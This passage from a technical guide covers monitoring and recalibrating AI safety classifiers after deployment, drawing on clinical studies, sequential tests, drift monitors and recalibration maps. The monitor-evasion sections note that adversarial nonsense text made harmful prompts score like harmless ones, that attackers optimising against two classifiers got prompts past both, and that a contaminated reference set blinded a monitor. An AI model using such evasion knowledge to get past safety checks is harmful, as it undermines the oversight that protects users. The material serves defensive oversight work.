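The first two rows follow from the formula for label shift, which adds the same amount to every message's log-odds. A fall in the base rate from 6% to 2%, for instance, gives an intercept of −1.14 and leaves the slope at 1. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports this pattern in simulated patients. When the rate of events changed steadily, the intercept of an unchanged model moved further from 0 in every period, but every slope stayed within 0.02 of 1.

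The Brier components help to interpret the third row because they show whether resolution has fallen, which recalibration can't fix. If it has, the first messages to read are the harmful ones that scored low. Many deliberate misspellings would suggest evasion, while an unfamiliar topic would suggest ordinary change.

A classifier's AUC can fall without the classifier getting worse, because samples that are more alike are harder to rank. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 models of heart disease on new patients. The median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of the fall arose because the new patients were more alike. A safety classifier's AUC could fall for the same reason if a forum's members all started discussing one heated subject.

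### Years of evidence from hospitals

Medical researchers have studied calibration decay for much longer than content moderation researchers have. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which patients would develop a kidney injury in hospital. They used US Department of Veterans Affairs hospital admissions from 2003 to build the models, then tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

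Van Calster and colleagues add that the AUC stayed around 0.75 while the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, the label shift formula would give an intercept of −0.23, which would lower a predicted risk of 10% to 8.1%. Davis and colleagues found a strong link between the falling rate and the overestimates. But the relation between patients' characteristics and kidney injury also changed, and the models' calibration diverged when that relation changed.

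EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, is a second example of a misleading average score. Van Calster and colleagues report that, across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Surgeons may have accepted riskier patients because care had improved. Someone who saw only the predictions would have concluded that surgery was becoming more dangerous.

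Decay can be small. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively minor drift in a Veterans Affairs model between 2016 and 2019. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked four AI systems in routine use at one healthcare organisation and found that calibration drifted in all four, often before any detectable change in ranking.

Three lessons probably carry over to moderation. A steady AUC doesn't show that calibration is steady, a changing base rate is an obvious first cause to check, and a fixed timetable for updates isn't enough. Davis and colleagues advise responding to periods of rapid drift instead of updating models only once or twice a year.

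Other conditions differ greatly between hospitals and moderation. Hospitals usually record deaths and kidney injuries as part of normal care, whereas a moderation team has to pay for each label. Users can also reword messages to get a lower score, which patients don't do with their symptoms. The models in these studies predicted events that happened to several patients in a hundred, while harmful messages can be far rarer. The relative stability of the neural network for kidney injury is also weak evidence about guard models, because they read free text whose vocabulary and topics can change within days.

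Van Calster and colleagues point out that a doctor who acts on a high predicted risk may prevent the event, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Moderation can avoid this problem because blocking a message doesn't change whether it is harmful, and annotators can still label it if the operator has kept a copy.

### How many labels a check needs

Large changes at high scores are easy to detect. Suppose messages in the top band score 0.9 on average, and the operator labels 100 of them. If the scores are calibrated, the standard error of the observed harm rate is

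√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03.

With a standard error of 3 percentage points, an observed rate of 80% would be about 3.3 standard errors below the expected 90%, which is strong evidence of decay.

This calculation compares the labels with the score itself. If the operator instead compares them with the labels from a launch sample of 100 messages, 90 of them harmful, both samples contribute random error. The standard error of the difference is then 0.05, so the same fall is only 2 standard errors. A large launch sample is worth labelling because the operator uses it in every later comparison.

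Low scores need far more labels. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the harm rate in the lowest band is still 0.1% or has doubled to 0.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, the number of labels is

n = [1.96 × √(0.001 × 0.999) + 0.84 × √(0.002 × 0.998)]² / 0.001² ≈ 9,900.

The labelled sample would contain about 10 harmful messages if the rate had not changed and about 20 if it had doubled. Labelling it would take 165 hours at a minute per message. If the operator also had to estimate the old rate from a sample of the same size, each sample would need about 23,500 labels.

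Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, call such rules imprecise because the right number depends on the model and the setting. The sample of 600 labels in the earlier section contained 141 harmful messages, enough to satisfy the rule, but only one came from the lowest band.

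### Rare and severe harms

Detecting a doubling in the rate of a rare harm takes a sample large enough to contain about 10 cases at the old rate. If one message in 100,000 asks for help with a biological weapon, the sample needs about a million labelled messages. Someone who labels 1,000 random messages a month would have an 89% chance of finding no such message in a year. Finding none in those 12,000 messages would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 1 in 4,000, which is 25 times the rate assumed here.

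Random samples can't show whether scores for the rarest harms have decayed, so it helps to sample a risky part of the traffic more heavily. Suppose half of the requests for a rare harm come from 1% of the traffic, which the operator can identify by topic or account history. If the rate of such requests there is 1 in 2,000, about 20,000 labels would be enough to detect a doubling. The other half of the requests would remain unmeasured.

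The operator should also investigate every confirmed case, record the score it received, and run regular attack tests. A single missed case can reveal a fault in the classifier long before the statistics do. None of this gives a calibrated probability, so the operator should report the upper limit on the harm rate for such a category and not claim that the low scores are correct.

### False alarms from repeated tests

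Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 12 independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, and over 52 weekly tests it is 93%. Dividing the results into groups and testing each one also raises the chance. An operator who tests 30 combinations of language and harm category has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a single month.

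Retesting a growing sample after each new label causes the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard confidence limit that should fail 10% of the time. The limit failed at that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as the data came in, the share of runs with at least one failure quickly rose above 10%.

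False alarms can waste time and prompt updates that make a model's calibration worse. In the simulations of patient survival, when the event rate stayed constant, updating the model gave it a worse calibration intercept and slope than leaving it alone.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the planned tests. With 12 tests a year, each uses a significance level of about 0.4%. The operator then needs about 75% more labels per month to keep the same chance of detecting a real change. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* tested the correction on five common drift detectors and likewise found that it reduced both false alarms and sensitivity.

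A cheaper method is to draw a fresh sample after each alarm and act only if the second test also detects a change. The chance of a false alarm in any month falls to 0.25%, or about 3% over a year. But if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

### A test in the form of a bet

Some tests remain valid however often the operator looks at the results. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that the scores are calibrated. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops such tests for weather forecasts of quantities such as temperature, but the same principle works for yes-or-no labels.

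The operator starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that the true odds of harm are twice what the scores imply. For a message with score s, the capital is multiplied by

- 2 / (1 + s) if the message is harmful, and
- 1 / (1 + s) if it is harmless.

If the score is correct, the average multiplier is

s × 2/(1 + s) + (1 − s) × 1/(1 + s) = 1,

so the bet is fair. Here are the first six labels of a sample.

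| Message | Score | Label | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Harmless | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Harmful | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Harmless | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.1 | Harmful | 1.82 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 0.9 | Harmful | 1.05 | 1.93 |
| 6 | 0.3 | Harmful | 1.54 | 2.97 |

The harmful message at 0.1 raises the capital far more than the one at 0.9, because it is more surprising. The operator raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20. With fair bets, the chance that capital starting at 1 ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, since its average would otherwise exceed 1. This limit on false alarms holds even if the operator checks after every label and never stops.

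This bet detects only scores that are too low. The operator can also detect scores that are too high by putting half the capital on a second bet that the odds have halved. After the six messages above, a stake of 1 on the second bet alone would have shrunk to 0.22, so the combined capital would be the average of 2.97 and 0.22, or about 1.6.

The test doesn't need sampling weights if the operator chose messages by score alone, because it checks only whether messages with a given score are harmful at the rate the score predicts. The messages must be unrelated, though. Five copies of one harmful message with a score of 0.1 would alone raise the capital from 1 to 19.9, so the operator has to remove duplicates first.

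The test still needs many labels when harms are rare. If the odds really have doubled, the capital takes on average about 50 labels to reach 20 when every message scores 0.3, about 800 when every message scores 0.01, and about 7,800 when every message scores 0.001.

### Cumulative sums and moving windows

A betting test usually loses most of its capital during a long period of good calibration. After 200 labels at a score of 0.3, the typical capital is about 0.00002. If the odds then double, the test needs about 190 labels just to get back to its starting value of 1.

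A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this delay. The simplest version is the running total of label minus score described earlier, but with messages ordered by arrival time instead of score. A change in the total's direction shows when calibration was lost. Franck and colleagues instead add up the logarithms of the multipliers in the betting test and reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so that old evidence of good calibration can't build up and hide a new fault.

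The simulation used scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with limits set so that a calibrated classifier had about a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each label. With calibrated scores, the first false alarm came after 234 labels on average. When the odds had doubled, the alarm came after 37. A second chart, which bets on a changed slope, took 28 labels to detect a slope of one half and 43 to detect a slope of 2.

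Because of the reset, a false alarm will eventually occur. At an average of 234 labels between false alarms, a team that labels 600 messages a month would get more than two a month, which is too many, so it would need stricter limits. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another option, which is to start a new sequential test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any of them does. If the operator starts one each month and each has a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 months.

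The calibration curve can also be adjusted slightly after each new outcome, so that recent outcomes count more than old ones. Davis calls the result a dynamic calibration curve in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*. A detector then checks whether the gap between the scores and the curve is growing. It can use an adaptive window, which lengthens while old and new errors are similar and drops the older data when they differ. After an alarm, the data left in the window are candidates for recalibration.

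Franck and colleagues believe that a 2020 version of this method works only for logistic regression models, but Davis says the methods suit any model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, which would include safety classifiers. The method was designed for hospitals, where outcomes arrive in a steady stream. With a few hundred labels a month, the curve would either adapt slowly or follow random noise.

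### Ignore changes that don't matter

No classifier is perfectly calibrated, so with enough labels a test will detect errors too small to affect any decision. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether performance has become worse by more than a chosen tolerance. They compute an upper limit for the average penalty at launch and a lower limit for the penalty since then, which remains valid however often the operator recalculates it. An alarm follows only if

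lower limit now > upper limit at launch + tolerance.

In the earlier example with 1,000 launch labels, the average Brier score was 0.106 and its upper limit would be roughly 0.12. With a tolerance of 0.01, the operator would act once the new lower limit exceeded 0.13. The method needs a penalty with a maximum value, so it works with the Brier score but not with log loss. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to the same problem and shows that, on average, it detects larger increases in the penalty sooner.

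However, the Brier score is unreliable for detecting label shift. Suppose a classifier gives every message a score of 0.06, and the base rate falls from 6% to 2%. The scores are now three times the base rate, but the Brier score improves from 0.056 to 0.021. Operators should therefore run a calibration test alongside the Brier score.

### Labels that arrive late

Annotators often label clear cases within days, while disputed ones wait for a senior reviewer. Suppose an operator samples 400 messages with similar scores. In the first week, annotators label 300 and find 30 harmful. The other 100 take a month, and 40 are harmful. The harm rate appears to be 10% after the first week but is 17.5% once all the labels arrive, so the latest scores would look too high every month.

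The operator should group labels by message date, not labelling date, and compare each month with earlier months as they stood at the same age. A report that can't wait for the missing labels can give a range. In this example, the final rate could be anywhere from 7.5%, if every missing label is harmless, to 32.5%, if every one is harmful.

Sequential tests can use late labels, and Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for labels that arrive in delayed batches. In a betting test, the operator must fix each bet before seeing the label and must not leave out messages because their labels are slow to arrive.

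A stricter limit is necessary if messages from the same waiting period may be related, as in a harassment campaign that lasts several weeks. For forecasts made k periods ahead, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) replaces the usual limit of 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm, with

2.718 × ln(k) / α.

With weekly batches, a four-week delay and an α of 5%, the capital would have to reach about 75 instead of 20. The operator would wait four weeks for the first labels and then need more of them before raising an alarm.

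## Watch for decay when labels are missing

A classifier scores every message within moments, but labels arrive later and cover only a small sample. In the meantime, an operator can watch the scores. A change in the scores can show that the traffic has changed, but not whether 70% of the messages that score 0.7 are still harmful.

### The same scores can have two explanations

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can work out a classifier's accuracy on new data from unlabelled examples alone. Even with complete knowledge of the old labelled data, you would have to assume something about how the data had changed.

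Calibration has the same problem. Suppose a classifier is calibrated at launch and later gives its high score twice as often.

| Score | Messages at launch | Harmful at launch | Messages later | Harmful later if each score keeps its harm rate | Harmful later under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 1,925 (24%) |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) | 1,925 (96%) |

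If the harm rate at each score hasn't changed, the base rate has risen from 18% to 26% and the classifier is still calibrated. Under label shift, the base rate is 38.5%, and a score of 0.1 is less than half the true harm rate for content with that score. The scores are identical in both cases, so you need labels to tell which one occurred.

Calibration can also fail while the scores stay the same, as in the earlier example with three scores. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports something close to this for a classifier trained on Telegram data from January. The study then tracked the classifier's average uncertainty, which is 1 minus its average confidence. If the confidence were calibrated, this would equal the error rate.

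| Month | Average uncertainty | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| January | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| February | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| March | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| April | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| May | 24.2% | 34.6% |

Between April and May, the error rate rose by nearly 4 percentage points while the uncertainty didn't change. Over the whole period, the classifier went from underconfident by 8 points to overconfident by 10. Its January results may look better than they should because its training data came from that month, but the gap also widened in every later month.

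### Compare new scores with a frozen reference

Leong tested a simple monitor for changes in a safety classifier's scores. It works in four steps.

1. Store a reference set of scores from normal traffic and never update it. Leong used the first 100 or 200 scores of each stream.
2. Keep a sliding window of the same number of recent scores, dropping the oldest as each new one arrives.
3. After each new score, calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For every possible cutoff, this compares the share of scores at or below it in the reference and in the window, and takes the largest gap.
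4. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams with no shift, noted the highest value in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

Here is an invented example with 200 scores in each set.

| Cutoff | Reference scores at or below it | Window scores at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 62% | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 90% | 68% | 0.22 |
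| 0.5 | 94% | 80% | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 95% | 0.04 |

If no other cutoff has a larger gap, the KS statistic is 0.22. Leong's threshold for Llama Guard 3 with this window was about 0.163, so the monitor would raise an alarm. The usual 5% limit for a single comparison of two such sets is lower, about 0.14. But the monitor makes a new comparison after every message, so it has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

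Leong ran the monitor 800 times, once for each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the shift began and the monitor stayed quiet on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%). It raised an alarm on every shifted stream, so the other 106 runs all involved false alarms. With a 100-item window, the average delay was 39.7 items. Leong later fixed a fault in the code that calculates the statistic and repeated all 800 runs, but the number of successes rose only from 693 to 694.

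These figures are weak evidence about calibration decay. Each stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 altered ones, most of them harmful. A perfect classifier would also have set off the alarm, because its scores would have jumped when the harmful prompts began. Leong says the test measures whether the alarm detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy.

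The change was also unusually abrupt. In a simulation where new material made up only part of the traffic, the KS monitor detected it in at least 80% of runs only when its share reached about 20%. A cumulative sum detected a share of 4%, but took about 930 messages.

### Set the alarm threshold on realistic traffic

Leong set the original thresholds using harmless prompts from a single collection. When the harmless traffic came from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Operators should therefore set the threshold using stored traffic from all their products and languages, collected while labels showed that calibration was stable.

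The number of false alarms also depends on the length of the stream. In the main experiment, between 2.0% and 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams with no shift set off a false alarm, depending on the classifier. A service with a million messages a month handles the equivalent of 2,000 such streams, so even at 2% it would get about 40 false alarms a month. To reduce false alarms, the operator can set the threshold using much longer streams or run the monitor on a small random sample of the traffic.

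### Look beyond the classifier's own scores

A successful attack can give harmful messages scores like those of ordinary traffic, so a score monitor can miss it. Leong tested the monitors of all four classifiers on 22 prompts with added nonsense text that had fooled one of the classifiers, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model. That classifier's monitor detected the attack in 2 of 40 runs, because most of the prompts now scored about 0.01, much like harmless ones. Llama Guard 3's monitor detected it in 14 of 40, because the added text hadn't fooled Llama Guard.

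Comparing two classifiers on each message worked better. Leong flagged a message if the two scores differed by more than they did on 95% of clean inputs. Of 49 attacks that scored as safe on DeBERTa, comparing its scores with Llama Guard 3's flagged 37, and comparing them with Text-Moderation's flagged 46. An attacker who can optimise against both classifiers can weaken this check. In a separate test with two closely related classifiers, such an attacker got 6 of 13 prompts past both.

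Operators can also monitor the text itself. Xin and colleagues compare how often short character sequences appear in old and new comments. This could reveal a new topic even if the classifier gives it the usual low scores, though not whether the new comments are harmful. They also monitor the rate of missed harm, but in their experiments they calculated it from true labels, so an operator without labels couldn't use it in that form.

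### Record missing scores as missing

A score monitor can't work properly if some of the scores didn't come from the model. As mentioned earlier, reasoning models return empty replies when their token limit is too low. Leong's software recorded these replies as 1.0, the most unsafe score, so 12 of 31 models seemed to rate everything as dangerous, including harmless questions. Leong at first suspected a side effect of their training.

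Recording empty replies as safe would be worse, because the system would let the unscored messages through. Harmful messages may also be more likely to produce empty replies. OpenAI's o3 returned a valid score for half of simple harmless questions at a limit of 46 tokens, but it needed a limit of 117 tokens to score half of the harmful prompts with added attack text. Those prompts were also longer, so harmfulness may not explain the difference.

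At a limit of 80 tokens, o3 scored only 13% of the attack prompts, while the fitted curve implies that it would score 99.7% of the harmless questions. Suppose 9,900 harmless and 100 harmful messages arrive that behave like Leong's test prompts. The model would fail to score about 28 harmless messages and 87 harmful ones. If the software recorded the missing scores as 0, 87 of the 100 harmful messages would look perfectly safe, and about three-quarters of those zeros would belong to harmful messages.

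The software should store a missing score as missing, along with the reason, and send the message to another classifier or a person. A rise in the share of missing scores should set off its own alarm. In Leong's test, raising the limit to 500 tokens let o3 and o4-mini score all 100 prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 99.

### Reweighting old labels can fail silently

Leong also tried using conformal prediction to adapt to a shift without new labels. This method returns a set of labels, which can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. The operator chooses how often the set should contain the correct label (here, 90% of the time) and uses old labelled examples to set the cutoff for including a label.

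After an alarm, the method gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. The ideal weight for an example x is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which is how common such messages are now, relative to before. Leong estimated it with a logistic regression trained to tell old embeddings from new ones, and kept every weight between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old examples from new traffic perfectly, so every old example was scored as completely unlike the new traffic and got the minimum weight of 0.1. With all the weights equal, reweighting had almost no effect. Llama Guard 3's prediction sets contained the correct label 89% of the time before the shift, but only 17.5% of the time on reworded harmful prompts. Reweighting raised this to just 19%.

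The software gave no error message. An operator can check for this failure by calculating the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If it equals the number of old examples, all the weights are the same. In one test, compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before the regression raised Llama Guard's coverage of jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5%.

But all the old examples in these tests were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful. The method assumes covariate shift, in which similar messages keep the same chance of being harmful, so the tests don't show how well it works when that assumption holds. An operator can't check the assumption without labels.

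### Why estimating accuracy from confidence is circular

The average of a classifier's confidence over unlabelled traffic equals its current accuracy only if the classifier is still calibrated. An operator therefore can't use that average on its own to check whether calibration has decayed.

An operator can't measure calibration error by using the classifier's own scores in place of labels. The reliability term of the Brier score adds up the squared gaps between each score s_k and the true harm rate h_k, which is unknown without labels. If the operator uses s_k as the estimate of h_k, every gap becomes s_k − s_k = 0, and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated even when it isn't. The estimated Brier score is then the average of s(1 − s), which in the three-score example stays at 0.106 while the true value rises to 0.158.

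Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which estimates a classifier's error rate without needing calibrated confidence. Suppose a guard gets 8% of its labelled launch examples wrong. The method sets a threshold so that 8% of the guard's launch verdicts have a confidence below it, say 0.83. If 12% of this month's verdicts fall below 0.83, the estimated error rate is 12%. In tests on image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

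It still assumes that errors and low confidence rise together. If the guard confidently scores a new insult at 0.02, it makes an error that doesn't show up among the low-confidence verdicts. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that confidence-based estimates in general fail under concept shift, because the model can stay confident in answers that have become wrong.

Rare harms make decay harder to track without labels. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), a study of medical images, argues that existing confidence-based methods do poorly when one class is much rarer than the other. It corrects the confidence for each class separately, using labelled validation data. This may give a better starting point, but the correction can also go out of date when the traffic changes.

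### Train a separate estimate of the guard's errors

Sandoval and Topcu estimate a guard's errors from its internal computations instead of its stated confidence. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV), uses small logistic regression models called probes. For Llama Guard 3, a probe takes the 4,096 numbers in the model's final layer when it gives its verdict and estimates the chance that the verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy.

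RCV uses one probe to estimate the chance that an item the guard called "safe" is harmful, and another to estimate the chance that an item it called "unsafe" is harmless. If the estimated chance of an error is above 50%, RCV reverses the verdict. Two probes agreed with the policy more often than a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons. On two datasets, reversing verdicts this way caught 35% and 70% of the harmful items that Llama Guard 3 had missed.

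RCV also uses the same estimates to detect drift. For each kind of verdict, it counts how often the estimated chance of error exceeds 5% and how often it exceeds 50%. It keeps a cumulative sum for each of these four counts, which grows when such verdicts are more common than during a clean reference period. RCV raises an alarm when any sum crosses its threshold.

To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu kept ten harm categories out of the probes' training data. They then added one category at a time to a recorded stream, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. RCV detected each category in all ten of its runs. At the median alarm, the new category made up 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 7,300 items had arrived since the category first appeared, and roughly 420 of them belonged to it.

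They also compared RCV with simpler monitors.

| Monitor | Runs with an alarm | Median share of new category at alarm | False alarms on clean streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCV | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS monitor on the guard's scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| Average thresholded confidence | Not reported | Not reported | 90 of 90 |

The KS monitor was only slightly slower than RCV and had no false alarms, so the case for RCV as an alarm is weak. Average thresholded confidence gave a false alarm every time, because the share of low-confidence verdicts was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in the clean test traffic. With a stricter setting, it gave 8 false alarms in 90. Garg and colleagues didn't design the method for continuous monitoring, so Sandoval and Topcu had to adapt it.

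### What RCV repairs

RCV's main advantage is that the operator can update the probes with few resources after an alarm. In a separate experiment with 100 episodes of drift, each alarm led to the following steps.

1. Label 300 fresh items drawn from the traffic mix at the time of the alarm, and refit the probes.
2. Test the new probes on another 300 labelled items.
3. Accept them if the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items blocked are each no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the drift.
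4. Otherwise label 300 more items and try again, up to four attempts in all. If the last one fails, fine-tune the guard.

The probes passed in 79 of the 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, including the 300 for testing. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, the probes passed in 87 episodes.

"Repaired" here means that the system met the standard, whether or not the update improved it. Among the 79 accepted updates, the share of harmful items caught rose in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. The median change was 1.4 percentage points. In many of these episodes, the old probes may already have been good enough.

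The evidence is also narrow. The drift was artificial, the monitoring and repair experiments covered only one guard, and the labels came from GPT-5-Nano. RCV estimates whether verdicts are right, so it wouldn't detect a drop in the guard's scores for harmful messages from 0.95 to 0.6 if the verdicts stayed the same. RCV's average error estimate is correct only while the probes are calibrated, which Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge is an assumption between refits.

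### When the operator can't see inside the guard

RCV needs access to the guard's internal state, which companies that sell guards as online services usually don't provide. On one dataset, a version of the probes that used only the guard's score caught 22% of the harmful items Llama Guard 3 had missed, while the full version caught 70%.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) instead trained outside models to use only the text and a guard's verdict to predict whether the verdict is right. It used 13 datasets and tested each model on a dataset that the model wasn't trained on. The models could still rank verdicts by reliability. In the best case, the guard's accuracy was about 37 percentage points higher on the fifth of verdicts that the model rated most reliable than on the fifth it rated least reliable.

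The models' probabilities were much less useful. Even the best model had an ECE of about 0.21, so the average of its probabilities could be far from the guard's true accuracy. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that such models can help choose which verdicts to review but shouldn't be used to estimate accuracy in production.

A small random sample of labels can correct a biased estimate. Suppose a model estimates that a guard gets 4.0% of 100,000 verdicts wrong. The operator labels a random 500 of them. For these 500, the model's average estimate is 4.2%, but the guard got 7.0% wrong, so the estimate is 2.8 points too low. Adding this difference to the overall estimate gives 6.8%. If the model predicts errors well, this corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the 500 labels alone.

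This approach is called prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses it in a sequential test that limits false alarms. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) also tests for rising errors and ignores harmless changes in traffic, but it uses no new labels, so its reliability depends on how accurate its error estimates remain after the shift.

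### Let an alarm trigger labelling

An alarm from any of these monitors is a reason to collect labels, but it doesn't by itself justify changing the scores or the threshold. Leong likewise recommends investigating and labelling a sample when a drift alarm occurs and two classifiers both give high scores.

1. Look for a technical cause, such as missing scores, a new traffic source or a new version of the classifier. Rescoring the fixed set of old messages will show whether the classifier has changed.
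2. Draw a fresh random sample from each score band, starting from the time of the alarm, and label it by the same rules as the launch sample.
3. Compare the new calibration curve with the launch curve, and recalibrate only if they clearly differ.
4. Separately, label some messages on which two classifiers disagree or which a probe marks as likely errors. These can reveal a fault quickly, but they don't belong in the calibration curve because the operator chose them for being suspicious.
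5. If calibration has held, add the new traffic to the monitor's reference set so that the same harmless change doesn't set off another alarm. Keep the original reference as well.

Keeping the original reference matters because adding harmful traffic to it can make a monitor less sensitive to such traffic. In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several harm categories one after another and added each to the reference after a successful repair. In two of the five sequences, the monitor eventually failed to detect a new category. By the end of one of these sequences, attack material made up more than half of the reference.

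No alarm went off, so no new labels were collected, and nobody could tell whether the missed categories had done any damage. Operators should therefore label a random sample every month, even when no monitor raises an alarm, and reserve some of the labelling budget for alarms. Sandoval and Topcu's median of 600 labels per episode is a reasonable first guess for the size of that reserve.

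## Recalibrate the scores

Recalibration replaces each score s with a new score m(s). The operator chooses the map m so that the new scores match the harm rates in recent labels, without changing the classifier. Fitting the map takes a few seconds, so nearly all of the effort goes into collecting the labels.

### Smooth maps

The simplest maps work on the log-odds of the score, z = ln(s / (1 − s)).

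**Temperature scaling** divides z by a single number T:

m(s) = σ(z / T).

A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away. Operators usually pick the T with the lowest log loss on labelled messages, though *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) mentions the Brier score as an alternative. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is, so this method can correct scores that are too extreme but not scores that are all too high.

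**Platt scaling** has an intercept as well as a slope:

m(s) = σ(a + b × z).

The monthly test fits this same line to find the calibration slope, so an operator who runs that test already has the map.

**Beta calibration** allows different slopes at the two ends of the scale:

m(s) = σ(a + b₁ × ln s − b₂ × ln(1 − s)).

For scores near 0, ln(1 − s) is almost zero, so b₁ mainly controls the map's shape there, while b₂ mainly controls it for scores near 1. If the two are equal, the formula reduces to Platt scaling. The third parameter makes the map more flexible but also more likely to fit noise.

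Here is Platt scaling on the eight messages that earlier illustrated isotonic regression. The best fit is a = −0.45 and b = 0.55.

| Old score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| After isotonic regression | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

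The old scores add up to 3.65, though only three messages are harmful. The Platt scores add up to 3, as they always do on the labels used for fitting. But the standard error of the slope is about 0.5, so eight labels are too few to tell whether the old scores needed correcting.

A thousand labels are much better, as the later sample in the example with three scores shows.

| Old score | Actual harm rate | Temperature scaling (T = 1.4) | Platt scaling |
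|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 65% | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Average | 22% | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Temperature scaling can't change a score of 0.5, and it makes the average score worse. Platt scaling brings every score to within about a percentage point of its correct value.

Platt scaling fails when the true curve isn't a straight line in log-odds. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) gives an example in which Platt scaling's scores stay miscalibrated even with unlimited data. All three smooth maps need scores strictly between 0 and 1, because they use logarithms that become infinite at 0 or 1.

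### Maps that follow the data more closely

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the harm rate never falls as the score rises. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that it can correct shapes that Platt's single sigmoid can't, but needs more labelled data. The eight messages are too few. A single harmful message turned a score of 0.9 into 1, and two harmless ones turned 0.05 and 0.10 into 0. If the next message with an old score of 0.05 is harmful, the log loss is infinite. Setting a minimum score above 0 and a maximum below 1 prevents that, but the ends of the curve still depend on very few labels.

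**Histogram binning** replaces every score in a bin with the bin's observed harm rate. With 200 labels in a bin, the standard error of that rate is at most 3.5 percentage points. The method makes no assumption about the curve's shape, so it can represent a range where the harm rate falls as scores rise. But all messages in a bin get the same new score, so if one bin runs from 0.7 to 1, the operator can no longer set a threshold at an original score of 0.9.

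| Method | Numbers to fit | Labels needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | About 100 can help | Scores that are all too high or all too low |
| Platt scaling | 2 | A few hundred, including dozens of harmful messages | Curves that bend in log-odds |
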